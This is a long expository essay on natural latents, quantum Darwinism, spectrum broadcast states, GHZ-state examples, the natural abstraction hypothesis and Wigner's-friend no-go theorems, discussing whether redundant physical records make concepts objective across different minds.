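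The "if" direction follows from the first corollary. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because any variable is independent of the rest given its own value. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. As a reader pointed out in a comment on *Natural Latents*, the converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but doesn't explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

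The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the whole first ticket, Alice can recover the colour from it, but Bob can't recover the digit from the colour. The two latents are equivalent only if both are natural.

Wentworth and Lorell expect real minds to use natural latents, because a predictor with limited memory would keep the smallest mediator, and a reasoner who can't rely on any single input would track what all the inputs have in common. The hypothesis depends on this claim, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

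Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given some quantity on which they always agree. Unless that quantity is constant, some combinations of values must be impossible, just as two tickets that always match in color cannot be red and blue. Even a little noise can make every combination possible. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. If the latent is a constant, the observables still share 0.53 bits of information. If the latent is X₁, conditioning on it makes them independent, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of X₁ undetermined.

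Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser definition, which allows a *stochastic* natural latent. This need not be a function of each observable, but once either observable is known, the other must give no further information about the latent. The coin's bias approximately meets this condition, with errors that add up to about one bit. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, they explain that stochastic latents gave much less satisfying guarantees of translation, so they wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one that is a function of each observable. In 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step turned out to be invalid.

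Lorell (2026) proved the result in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function has a total error of at most C times the total error of any stochastic latent. Lorell's C was 1,771, but contributors soon lowered it to 96 and found that it can't go below about 1.95. With C = 96, the theorem is informative only when the stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of the shared information. For the coin, it allows an error of about 96 bits, although ignoring the correlation gives an error of only 3.9 bits.

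Natural latents capture only what all the observables have in common. *A Summary of Condensation* (2026) describes a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat, which allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. In one example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups, so some information is common to one cluster, some to one group, and some to all 36 points. In the best model, the latents that contribute to any set of points contain no more information than the points themselves. If two models achieve this perfectly, then for each subset, its latent and the latents of all larger sets that include it are, taken together, equivalent in both models. The uniqueness of natural latents is the special case in which all the shared information belongs to the full set.

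### From spectrum broadcast states to natural latents

Mediation and redundancy closely resemble the conditions that Le and Olaya-Castro combine in their theorem about objective states. Neither their paper nor Wentworth and Lorell's draws this connection, but it follows from the two sets of definitions.

In a state with spectrum broadcast structure, each fragment perfectly identifies the system's pointer state i, and the fragments are otherwise uncorrelated. Suppose each observer measures one fragment, and observer k gets the result xₖ. With M for the measurement operators, the joint probability is

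P(i, x₁, …, xₙ) = pᵢ × Tr(M_{x₁}ρᵢ⁽¹⁾) × ⋯ × Tr(M_{xₙ}ρᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾).

For a fixed i, the right-hand side is a product with one factor for each observer. The results are therefore independent given i, so the pointer index mediates. Mediation holds whatever the observers measure, but redundancy depends on their choice. A fragment's possible states do not overlap, so some measurement of the fragment identifies i with certainty. If every observer makes such a measurement, i is a function of each result, and the pointer index is a natural latent.

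Suppose two observers make any other measurements and find that some feature of their results always matches. That feature is redundant, and i still mediates between the results, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem the feature must be a function of i. A spectrum broadcast state therefore has no second, incompatible observable on which two observers would also agree perfectly.

The match is also close in realistic cases. In the example of a thousand environment qubits whose possible states have overlaps of 0.9, an observer with a hundred of them misidentifies the system's value about twice in ten billion attempts, so the redundancy error is less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

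Strong quantum Darwinism makes the pointer value readable in every fragment but allows other correlations between fragments, so it implies redundancy but not mediation. In an example from Le and Olaya-Castro, the fragments are all 1 or all 2 when the system is in one state, and all 3 or all 4 when it is in the other. The system's state is redundant, but it doesn't mediate between the fragments because they share another bit, which distinguishes 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The natural latent over the fragments is the number from 1 to 4, and it is still natural for the measurement results if a superposition replaces the mixture of all 1s and all 2s. Le and Olaya-Castro count the system's state as objective in both cases, so objectivity in their sense is weaker than naturalness.

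In the three-fragment counterexample to their published formula for strong independence, the fragments are 000 in one case and 111, 122, 212 or 221 in the other. This example has no natural latent, because the only thing every fragment reveals is the system's state, which mediates between any two fragments but not among all three. Mediation, like the corrected strong independence, has to hold for all the observables jointly.

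### Two natural latents in one GHZ state

A natural latent of measurement results doesn't imply that the underlying state has spectrum broadcast structure. The GHZ state of N qubits,

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2,

shows this clearly, because it can have two natural latents that belong to incompatible measurements.

If observers measure every qubit in the 0/1 basis, all the results agree. Each block of qubits reveals the common bit, however the qubits are divided. That bit determines every result, so it is a natural latent over the blocks. This remains true if some qubits are lost, as long as each block keeps at least one.

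If the observers instead measure every qubit in the +/− basis, the two halves of the superposition interfere. The amplitudes cancel for every string of results with an odd number of minuses, and the strings with an even number are equally likely. For four qubits there are eight possible strings: all plus, all minus, and the six with two of each.

If the four qubits are divided into two blocks of two, either both blocks have an odd number of minuses or both have an even number. This parity is redundant, since either block determines it. It also mediates between the blocks, because they are independent once the parity is known. When both are odd, for example, each is equally likely to be +− or −+, whatever the other is. Parity is therefore a natural latent over the two blocks, and the same holds for any N as long as the blocks together contain every qubit.

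With three blocks, the total number of minuses is still even, but any two blocks are now completely independent. The only variable that one can read from each block is therefore a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the blocks, because their three parities must still sum to an even number, so there is no natural latent.

Losing one qubit from a block has the same effect on the other two blocks as ignoring that whole block. Every string of measurement results for the remaining qubits is then equally likely, and the blocks are uncorrelated.

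| Measurement | Division of the qubits | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Any number of blocks, even if some qubits are lost | The common bit |
| + or − | Two blocks that include every qubit | Parity |
| + or − | Three or more blocks that include every qubit | None |
| + or − | Any blocks, with at least one qubit lost | Only a constant |

Two blocks that cover the whole state are equivalent to a Bell pair, which Riedel excludes by requiring a third record. He attributes the special role of three records to the monogamy of entanglement, the principle that a system strongly entangled with one partner cannot be strongly entangled with another. In the GHZ state, the common bit can have N records, but parity never has more than two.

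But three blocks are not always enough. In the Shor code's grid, the sign is natural over any number of rows. If someone instead measures every qubit as 0 or 1, each column gives the same string of bits, and that string is natural over any number of columns. So Riedel's limit on the size of the records is still necessary.

Parity is also extremely sensitive to noise. Suppose a 100-qubit GHZ state is divided into halves and each measurement has a 1 per cent chance of error. The two parities then disagree 43 per cent of the time, so they are almost useless as records. The common bit is barely affected, because a majority vote among 50 qubits fails only about once in 10³⁶ attempts. *Quantum Darwinism Redundant Records of Emergence* uses a definition of records as correlations that withstand noise, often because they are redundant, and parity would not meet it.

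Even the common bit need not be permanent. Riedel notes that physicists have made different configurations of about 10,000 nucleons interfere, which in a sense involves 10,000 records. The natural latent conditions describe a distribution of results, not whether someone could still undo the process that produced it.

### What does not carry over

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about classical variables with a single joint probability distribution. The 0/1 results and the +/− results of a GHZ state have no such distribution, because nobody can measure both on the same qubits. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to the common bit and the parity, and the state can have both without contradiction. If one observer measures half of the qubits as 0 or 1 while another measures the rest as + or −, their results are independent and they have nothing to agree on. The theorems apply only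 once the observers have settled on what to measure, and for quantum systems that choice is much of what a theory of macrostates should explain.

Replacing the classical entropies with quantum ones doesn't solve the problem. For classical variables, H(Λ|X) = 0 means that X determines Λ. For a quantum system S and a fragment F, the same condition, H(S|F) = H(SF) − H(F) = 0, is equivalent to I(S:F) = H(S), the plateau of the original quantum Darwinism. The counterexamples to the plateau show that this condition doesn't guarantee a readable record.

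The theorem itself also fails for one of those counterexamples, the two entangled pairs with one fragment from each. The system's entropy given either fragment is zero, so by this measure the system is redundant. The fragments are uncorrelated with each other, so a constant mediates between them. If the theorem held, the constant would determine the system, so the system's entropy would be zero, but it is two bits. The classical proof fails because it assumes that entropy given the fragments can't be negative, and here the system's entropy given both fragments is −2 bits.

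The assumption that two agents make the same predictions is also weaker in quantum theory than it looks. Suppose Alice believes that a set of qubits is in a GHZ state, while Bob believes that a coin toss has set all of them to 0 or all to 1. They make identical predictions for 0/1 measurements and find the same natural latent. For +/− measurements on two blocks, Alice expects the parities always to match, and Bob expects them to match half the time. Two agents can therefore translate their concepts perfectly for one set of measurements and still disagree about the system's state.

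The assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way matters even without quantum mechanics. Suppose there are four coins in a row, where the first always matches the second and the third always matches the fourth. If Alice compares the first and third coins with the second and fourth, she finds a natural latent of two bits. If Bob compares the first two coins with the last two, the pairs are independent and his natural latent is a constant. Their latents differ even though they agree on the probability of every arrangement of the coins. For quantum systems, dividing the world means choosing a tensor-product structure, which the Hamiltonian and the state do not determine on their own.

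## From redundant records to objective abstractions

Redundancy is a property of physical records, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about concepts. An argument from one to the other needs five steps:

1. Separate parts of the world contain many records of each macroscopic fact.
2. Physics makes the set of widely recorded facts nearly unique.
3. A mind that learns from small local samples reaches those facts and little else.
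4. Very different minds therefore form concepts for the same facts.
5. Those concepts are therefore objective.

No single author defends the whole argument. Zurek and his collaborators supply most of the physics, and Wentworth and Lorell supply most of the reasoning about minds. Each step holds for some familiar things, but the best examples of one step are often not the best examples of the next.

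### Facts with few records

A pebble's position on a sunny beach illustrates the argument well. Riedel and Zurek estimated that sunlight copies a dust grain's position a hundred million times in a microsecond, though in a form the eye cannot read. Strasberg points out that a macroscopic object, such as a pebble, reflects light in patterns that people can read, even if the object was never in a superposition of positions.

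A grey pebble five centimetres across reflects about 7 × 10¹⁷ visible photons a second in full sunlight. An eye one metre away, with a pupil three millimetres wide, catches nearly a trillion of them each second. A hemisphere one metre in radius has room for about 900,000 such pupils, so people at that distance could read roughly that many separate records of the pebble's position.

The temperature at the centre of a planet has many records, since any cubic metre of matter there would reveal it, but they are all at the centre. There is much less evidence outside. Suppose two round planets have the same radius and the same rocky mantle, 4.5 times as dense as water. One has a core of density 12 that fills 13 per cent of its volume, and the other has a core of density 8 that fills 29 per cent. Both have an average density of 5.5, so they have the same mass and exactly the same gravity outside.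 Any number of astronomers could photograph these planets and time their moons, and they would all agree, but they would not learn which planet had which core.

Rarer kinds of evidence would distinguish the planets. Their moments of inertia differ by about 4 per cent, which affects how they spin, and earthquake waves would take different paths through them. Geophysicists learned about the Earth's core from such waves, using large earthquakes, seismographs on several continents and a good deal of calculation. The core is macroscopic and "core" is a useful concept, so a fact can be macroscopic, and a concept useful, without many accessible records.

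The philosopher Lucy Mason, who defines records as correlations that withstand noise, reaches a similar conclusion about classical behaviour in general. She considers records sufficient for this behaviour but not necessary, because some environments are so noisy that they distort every record as soon as it forms. A weaker version of the argument can survive this. Many macroscopic facts have many accessible records, and that may be enough for different minds to share many of their concepts, though not all.

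### Which variables count as the observations

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems make a natural latent unique only for a given choice of observables. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this a main point of their 2023 critique of Wentworth's research. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of some point, so their positions share information. Physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which share none. If the particles are always both at +1 or both at −1, for instance, their positions share one bit, but their separation is always zero and reveals nothing about the centre of mass. Physicists routinely use both descriptions, and the critics knew of no good theory for extracting the right one.

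Wentworth replied that the local structure of the world provides a strongly preferred way to divide it. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, because a mind does not sense the world in that form. Each patch can still be redescribed on its own, but this is harmless. Any reversible relabelling of the observable X₁ does not change the entropy H(Λ|X₁), so a redundant latent stays redundant.

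One of the critics remained sceptical because centre-of-mass coordinates seem reasonable, and because many small redescriptions of overlapping patches can add up to one that mixes the whole system.

Riedel, who faces the same difficulty in defining branches of the wavefunction, then joined the discussion and answered that he and several other physicists ground the preferred variables in spatial locality. In their approach, the division into branches should stay the same after any operation on a single patch of space, but it may change under operations that mix distant patches.

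The two-particle example looks less troubling if the observables are what minds receive. Suppose several people photograph the pair from different places. Each photograph determines both positions, and therefore also the centre of mass and the separation. The natural latent over the photographs is the same whether it is described by the two positions or by the centre of mass and the separation. The choice between these descriptions matters only if the particles themselves are the observables, and nobody at any one place could determine the centre of mass of two distant particles without first collecting signals from both.

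Locality does not settle which distances count. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has wiped it out for someone in another galaxy. Similarly, a human eye a thousand kilometres from the pebble would catch less than one of its photons per second, even through empty space. A fact is therefore widely recorded only relative to a range of distances, much as Riedel's theorem about recorded observables needs a length ℓ. A wide range of distances gives much the same list of facts for creatures of roughly human size, but it is less clear that a creature the size of a bacterium would arrive at that list.

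### What a small sample contains

People acquire most of their data from light, and Zurek stresses that their eyes intercept only a very small fraction of it. This might suggest that they can learn only information that many parts of the light carry.

That inference is too strong, because most of the information in a small sample is not redundant. If each pixel of a camera catches 10,000 photons on average, the count varies randomly by about 100 from one photograph to the next, which amounts to 8.7 bits of noise per pixel. A photograph with ten million pixels therefore contains about 87 million bits that no other photograph shares.

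A sample's information about other samples is, almost by definition, the information they share. The claim about minds therefore has to include their goals. A mind that wants to predict what it will see next, or what somebody else can see, has a reason to keep the shared information and discard the rest.

Such a mind must also be able to extract the common part. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that information theory leaves out the computation this takes. For some reversible functions f, f(X) is easy to compute from X, but recovering X from f(X) is infeasible in practice, even though f(X) contains all the information in X. With encrypted radio, for example, every receiver gets a complete copy of the signal, and if the key is short and the message long, the signal generally determines the message. By an entropy measure, the message is then as redundant as the position of a pebble, but only people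 with the key can read it.

Observers with different senses can agree about an object because different channels often record the same variable. Most interactions record position, so a person who sees a pebble, a bat that locates it by echo and someone who touches it would agree on where it is.

Other properties are accessible to fewer kinds of observer. Human vision reduces the whole spectrum of a surface to three numbers, so two paints can look identical to people and different to an animal that sees ultraviolet. A dog can follow the scent of somebody who left an hour ago, a record that people nearby cannot read. A detector that responded only to neutrinos would detect the core of the Sun, but the beach and nearly all the rest of the Earth would be transparent to it.

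Instruments narrow the differences in which records observers can access. Physicists, for example, have built detectors for neutrinos, which human senses cannot register. Two species that could both build instruments would have access to much the same records, though they might still look for different things. Hartle left open whether creatures in our realm could evolve to register quite different quantities, and being able to build instruments does not settle the question.

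### Pebbles and dogs

Even where every mind has access to the same records, redundancy gives a very fine description of the world. Suppose a strip of beach 100 metres long and 10 metres wide has 100,000 pebbles on it, and every good photograph shows each pebble's position to the nearest centimetre. Each position takes about 23 bits to specify, so the photographs share more than two million bits. A natural latent is the largest variable that every observable determines, so the natural latent over these photographs includes the position of every pebble, which nobody's concept of a beach includes.

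Getting closer to the ordinary concept requires comparing different things. Separate stretches of beach share the kind of rock, the usual size of the pebbles and the slope of the ground, but not the positions of individual pebbles. The physics of scattered light gives no reason to compare stretches of beach rather than photographs of one stretch.

The concept of a dog is even further removed from the records carried by light. Light scattered off a dog contains many records of where it stands and which way its tail points, but the concept includes neither. It rests on similarities among many animals, most of which any one person will never see. These similarities do result from copying, since dogs inherited copies of the same ancestors' DNA. But that copying happened through reproduction over thousands of generations, and it is unrelated to the copying of one animal's present state into its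 surroundings. Some similarities involve no copying at all. Sand dunes look alike in deserts that have never exchanged sand, because wind moves sand in the same way everywhere.

Wentworth and Lorell's definitions apply to any observables, so a defender can apply them to the animals themselves. The common features of dogs are then a latent over all the world's dogs, and one dog's genome is a latent over that dog's cells. A latent that covers more of the world is more likely to matter to any particular mind, which would explain why people have a word for dogs but not for most individual genomes.

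This seems a reasonable start, but it has trouble with details. Two dachshunds have much more in common than two dogs picked at random, so the latent for "dog" doesn't account for all the correlation between them. One then needs further latents for breeds, as in Eisenstat's theory of condensation. The features that objects share also aren't always the ones that matter. One commenter gives the example of a mouse, which has to escape from the first cat it meets and can't wait until it has seen five. Another commenter asked about numbers, since a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but none of them contains any information about there being three.

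A reader of Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) complained that natural latents lump together objects, such as one particular tree, and concepts, such as "tree". The complaint may be unfair to natural latents, which can be defined over either, but it is a serious problem for any argument that starts from quantum Darwinism. Scattered light explains how different minds come to agree about a particular tree, but not why they group it with other trees.

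### Records and laws

Redundancy does not determine which properties of a single object deserve a concept. Any small patch of a turning gear is enough to infer the gear's rotation speed and temperature, and therefore any combination of the two. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that such combinations are functions of redundant information but not natural abstractions.

We can tell the difference by checking whether a quantity's current value is enough to predict its later value. Suppose friction halves the gear's speed every minute, and the gear's excess temperature over the room halves every ten minutes (ignoring the heat from friction). Speed and excess temperature then each follow their own law, but their sum does not. A gear that turns 10 times a second and is 20 degrees warmer than the room has a sum of 30, and so does one that turns 20 times a second and is 10 degrees warmer. A minute later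 the sums are 23.7 and 19.3.

Wentworth had traced the importance of quantities such as temperature and momentum to local conservation. In his comment on the critique, Riedel agreed, but thought this left out what physicists usually consider their most important practical feature, their usefulness for prediction. Most variables cannot be predicted from their present values alone, because their future depends on a great many other variables. But hydrodynamic variables obey closed equations, and the remaining microscopic variables are usually about as random as they can be, so nobody has to simulate them.

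Wentworth's 2025 account comes close to an observer-independent macrostate in its main example, a gas of colliding molecules. The example is attractive because it hardly mentions minds. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so after a short time even a superintelligence could predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

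Wentworth's Telephone Theorem extends the idea to any long chain of states in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first state cannot increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever information survives a long chain is therefore nearly conserved from one state to the next. Wentworth grants that this work may identify which variables belong in high-level laws, but that it does little to establish what those laws are.

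Mason argues that records and predictive laws are connected more deeply. Philosophers say that a macroscopic variable M *screens off* the microscopic details if the details make no further difference to anyone who knows M:

P(future | M, details) ≈ P(future | M).

Her account of records implies a similar condition. A footprint is a record because its shape depends on the boot and hardly at all on which grains of mud went where:

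P(record | event, details) ≈ P(record | event).

In quantum Darwinism, the interference terms that decoherence has spread through the whole environment are among the details that make no difference to a measurement on a small fragment.

Mason uses screening off to explain why decoherence alone is too weak a sign of classical behaviour. A single photon of the right wavelength can decohere an atom in a superposition of two places. But that photon could fairly easily meet the atom again and undo the effect, so the photon's state still matters to what the atom does next. Once many photons have scattered, the return of one changes almost nothing, and the atom's classical behaviour is stable.

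This explains why records and laws so often occur together, but it does not show that they involve the same variables. Newspapers and websites contain millions of copies of last week's lottery numbers, and these copies withstand a great deal of noise, but they do not help predict next week's numbers. Conversely, the slow circulation of rock deep in the Earth's mantle obeys laws but leaves few readable records.

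Requiring both records and laws would rule out the lottery numbers and the mixtures of speed and temperature. It would not rule out the pebbles' positions, since each is well recorded and follows a reliable law, that pebbles mostly stay where they are. A walker ignores these positions because they don't matter for walking, while someone looking for a lost ring among the pebbles might study every one. Minds therefore select from what physics makes available according to their memory and purposes, and minds with similar needs will make similar choices.

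Some concepts depend on the mind even more directly. A reader of Wentworth's plan doubts that love and humour, which people find natural, would be natural for a mind built differently from ours. Minds with the same information may also organise it differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite experiments published in 2023 by Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda, in which neural networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different internal representations, even with the same architecture and order of training data. Translation between such networks may be possible in principle, but the theorems about natural latents do not cover how hard it is.

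### Agreement and objectivity

A concept may not be objective in every sense even if two different minds settle on it. Quantum Darwinism requires only that many observers can find out a value and agree on it. *Emergence of noncontextuality under quantum Darwinism* (2021) notes that this notion of objectivity is also called "inter-subjectivity" because it depends on what observers experience. Le and Olaya-Castro acknowledge this about their own definition and leave the wider debate aside.

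*Thermodynamic Constraints on the Emergence of Intersubjectivity in Quantum Systems* (2025) defines ideal intersubjectivity by whether many observers can independently learn about a system's *initial* state and get the same outcome. Like Strasberg's past redundancy, this definition covers measurements that destroy what they measure, such as photon detection, where everyone in the room can hear the detector click and agree that a photon arrived. Strong quantum Darwinism excludes such measurements.

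Brandão and colleagues proved that most observers learn about the same observable, but they may not be able to learn its value. *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (2025) proposes measures of how much observers agree about the value, and finds that, in a solvable model, pointer states can lead to consensus but superpositions of them do not.

The result is stronger than the word "intersubjective" suggests. Whether the light around a pebble contains a million readable records of its position is a fact about the light, whether or not anyone is there, although the choice of which records to call readable depends on observers. The limit is that agreement about values does not extend to concepts. People who look up from the same place see the same stars in the same directions, and they can agree perfectly about which stars belong to Orion once somebody has explained the figure.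 Different cultures have nevertheless drawn different figures among those stars, and their agreement about positions does not make any one figure more real than the others.

### Wigner's friend

Agreement between observers also presupposes that each of them has found something definite. Eugene Wigner's thought experiment of 1961 puts this in doubt. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a qubit in the state |+⟩ and sees either 0 or 1. Wigner, who is outside, applies quantum theory to the entire laboratory and describes it by

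(|0⟩|friend saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|friend saw 1⟩)/√2.

If Wigner opens the door and asks the friend, they will agree about the result. *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) explains that their two descriptions never give observably contradictory predictions in this simple case. But suppose Wigner could instead measure whether the whole laboratory, including the friend, is in the state above. According to his description, the answer is certainly yes. If the friend's observation had put the laboratory into one of the two alternatives, the answer would be yes only half the time.

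Di Biagio and Rovelli (2020), in *Stable Facts, Relative Facts*, build an account of the classical world on this difference. It belongs to relational quantum mechanics, Rovelli's interpretation, in which every interaction establishes a fact, but only relative to the systems that take part. Facts aᵢ are *stable* for Wigner if he can reason about them with ordinary probabilities:

P(b) = Σ P(b|aᵢ)P(aᵢ).

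In the sealed laboratory, let b be the answer yes. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so the friend's result is not a stable fact for Wigner. If some photons escape, and their two possible states have an overlap c, the left side becomes (1 + c)/2 and the error falls to c/2. The overlaps of separate photons multiply, so the error soon becomes negligible as more escape.

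According to *The Relational Interpretation of Quantum Physics* (2021), stable facts describe the whole macroscopic world, but their stability is always approximate. It is also relative to what an observer can reach, since someone who also controlled the escaped photons could still detect interference. No fact is absolute on this interpretation, even facts about pebbles and planets, which are as stable as facts get.

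A 2020 theorem by Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues gives people who reject the interpretation a reason to take it seriously. Two friends, Charlie and Debbie, sit in separate laboratories and each measure one of a pair of entangled particles, with results c and d, each +1 or −1. Alice, outside Charlie's laboratory, chooses either to ask him for c or to measure the whole laboratory, with result a. Bob has the same choice for Debbie's laboratory, with result d or b.

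*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) lists the theorem's three assumptions, together called Local Friendliness. The first is that observed events are absolute, meaning c and d exist whether or not anyone asks for them. The second is that Alice's and Bob's choices are independent of other relevant events. The third is that a choice in one place does not affect events far away.

Consider the runs in which Alice and Bob both measure whole laboratories. If observed events are absolute, all four numbers exist in each of these runs. The other two assumptions imply that the statistics of the remaining runs must come from the same joint distribution of a, b, c and d. For any four such numbers,

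ab + ad − cb + cd = a(b + d) + c(d − b).

One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of the whole expression cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts that suitable measurements can raise it to 2√2, about 2.83.

This limit is the same as in Bell's theorem when each outside observer has two choices. With three choices, some correlations break Bell's limits but still satisfy Local Friendliness, because its assumptions are weaker than Bell's. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* therefore treats the result as a constraint even on theories that accept Bell's kind of nonlocality.

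The theorem does not prove that facts are relative, because it leaves open the alternatives set out in *Adlam's Frame* (2026). Quantum theory may fail at some scale, as collapse theories hold, or events may have nonlocal or otherwise unusual correlations, as they do in the pilot-wave theory. If neither is true, observed events are not absolute. In *A God's eye view is made impossible by quantum mechanics*, Cavalcanti uses a version of the theorem he developed with Howard Wiseman and Eleanor Rieffel to argue that there is no single complete story of what happens in the universe. That conclusion depends on rejecting the alternatives.

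Experiments do not yet force the choice. Bong and colleagues violated the inequalities using single photons as the friends, but many people would not call a photon an observer. In Cavalcanti's version, the friend is an AI program that an experimenter could run backwards on a quantum computer. He notes that this would take a computer vastly larger and more reliable than any that exists.

*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics (2021)* objects that Di Biagio and Rovelli's derivation of stable facts in relational quantum mechanics is circular. To show that the friend's result is stable for Wigner, they let Wigner reason as if an interaction between the friend and the environment had already produced a definite fact, which the theory allows only for facts that are already stable. The objection seems right about what exists, but the formula still correctly predicts that Wigner will see almost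 no interference.

The other difficulty is agreement between observers. Di Biagio and Rovelli hold that Wigner and his friend will never find a contradiction when they compare results, because any interaction leaves their results correlated for Wigner. But *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026) points out that what the friend says, as Wigner hears it, may still differ from what she believes she saw. If so, even "we agree" is true only relative to one of the speakers, and an account of objectivity as agreement between observers has no neutral standpoint from which to check that agreement.

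This is a problem for anyone who wants the last step of the argument to establish observer-independent reality, but it makes no practical difference to whether different minds converge on the same description of a pebble. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) states that the theorem concerns someone who can perform arbitrary quantum operations on an observer *and its environment*.

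Rivlin, Engineer and Baumann (2025), in *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios*, modelled laboratories that contain such an environment. Alice and Bob cannot violate the inequality if they measure only the particles and the friends. They also cannot violate it when the interaction copies the result widely and each laboratory settles into a steady state, because the two laboratories are then no longer entangled.

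They also studied errors in the friends' records. If asking a friend gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the limit rises from 2 to 2 + 4ε, which reaches the quantum maximum of 2√2 at ε ≈ 0.21. In their simulations, friends made of two to four qubits had average error rates above this, so no violation could appear. Larger friends kept better records, but larger laboratories should also lose their entanglement more thoroughly. They leave open whether an intermediate size would allow a violation once the interactions do more than copy.

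A human friend is far outside the range of these simulations. A person emits more than 10²² thermal photons every second, and any that leave through a window are soon too far away for anyone to catch.
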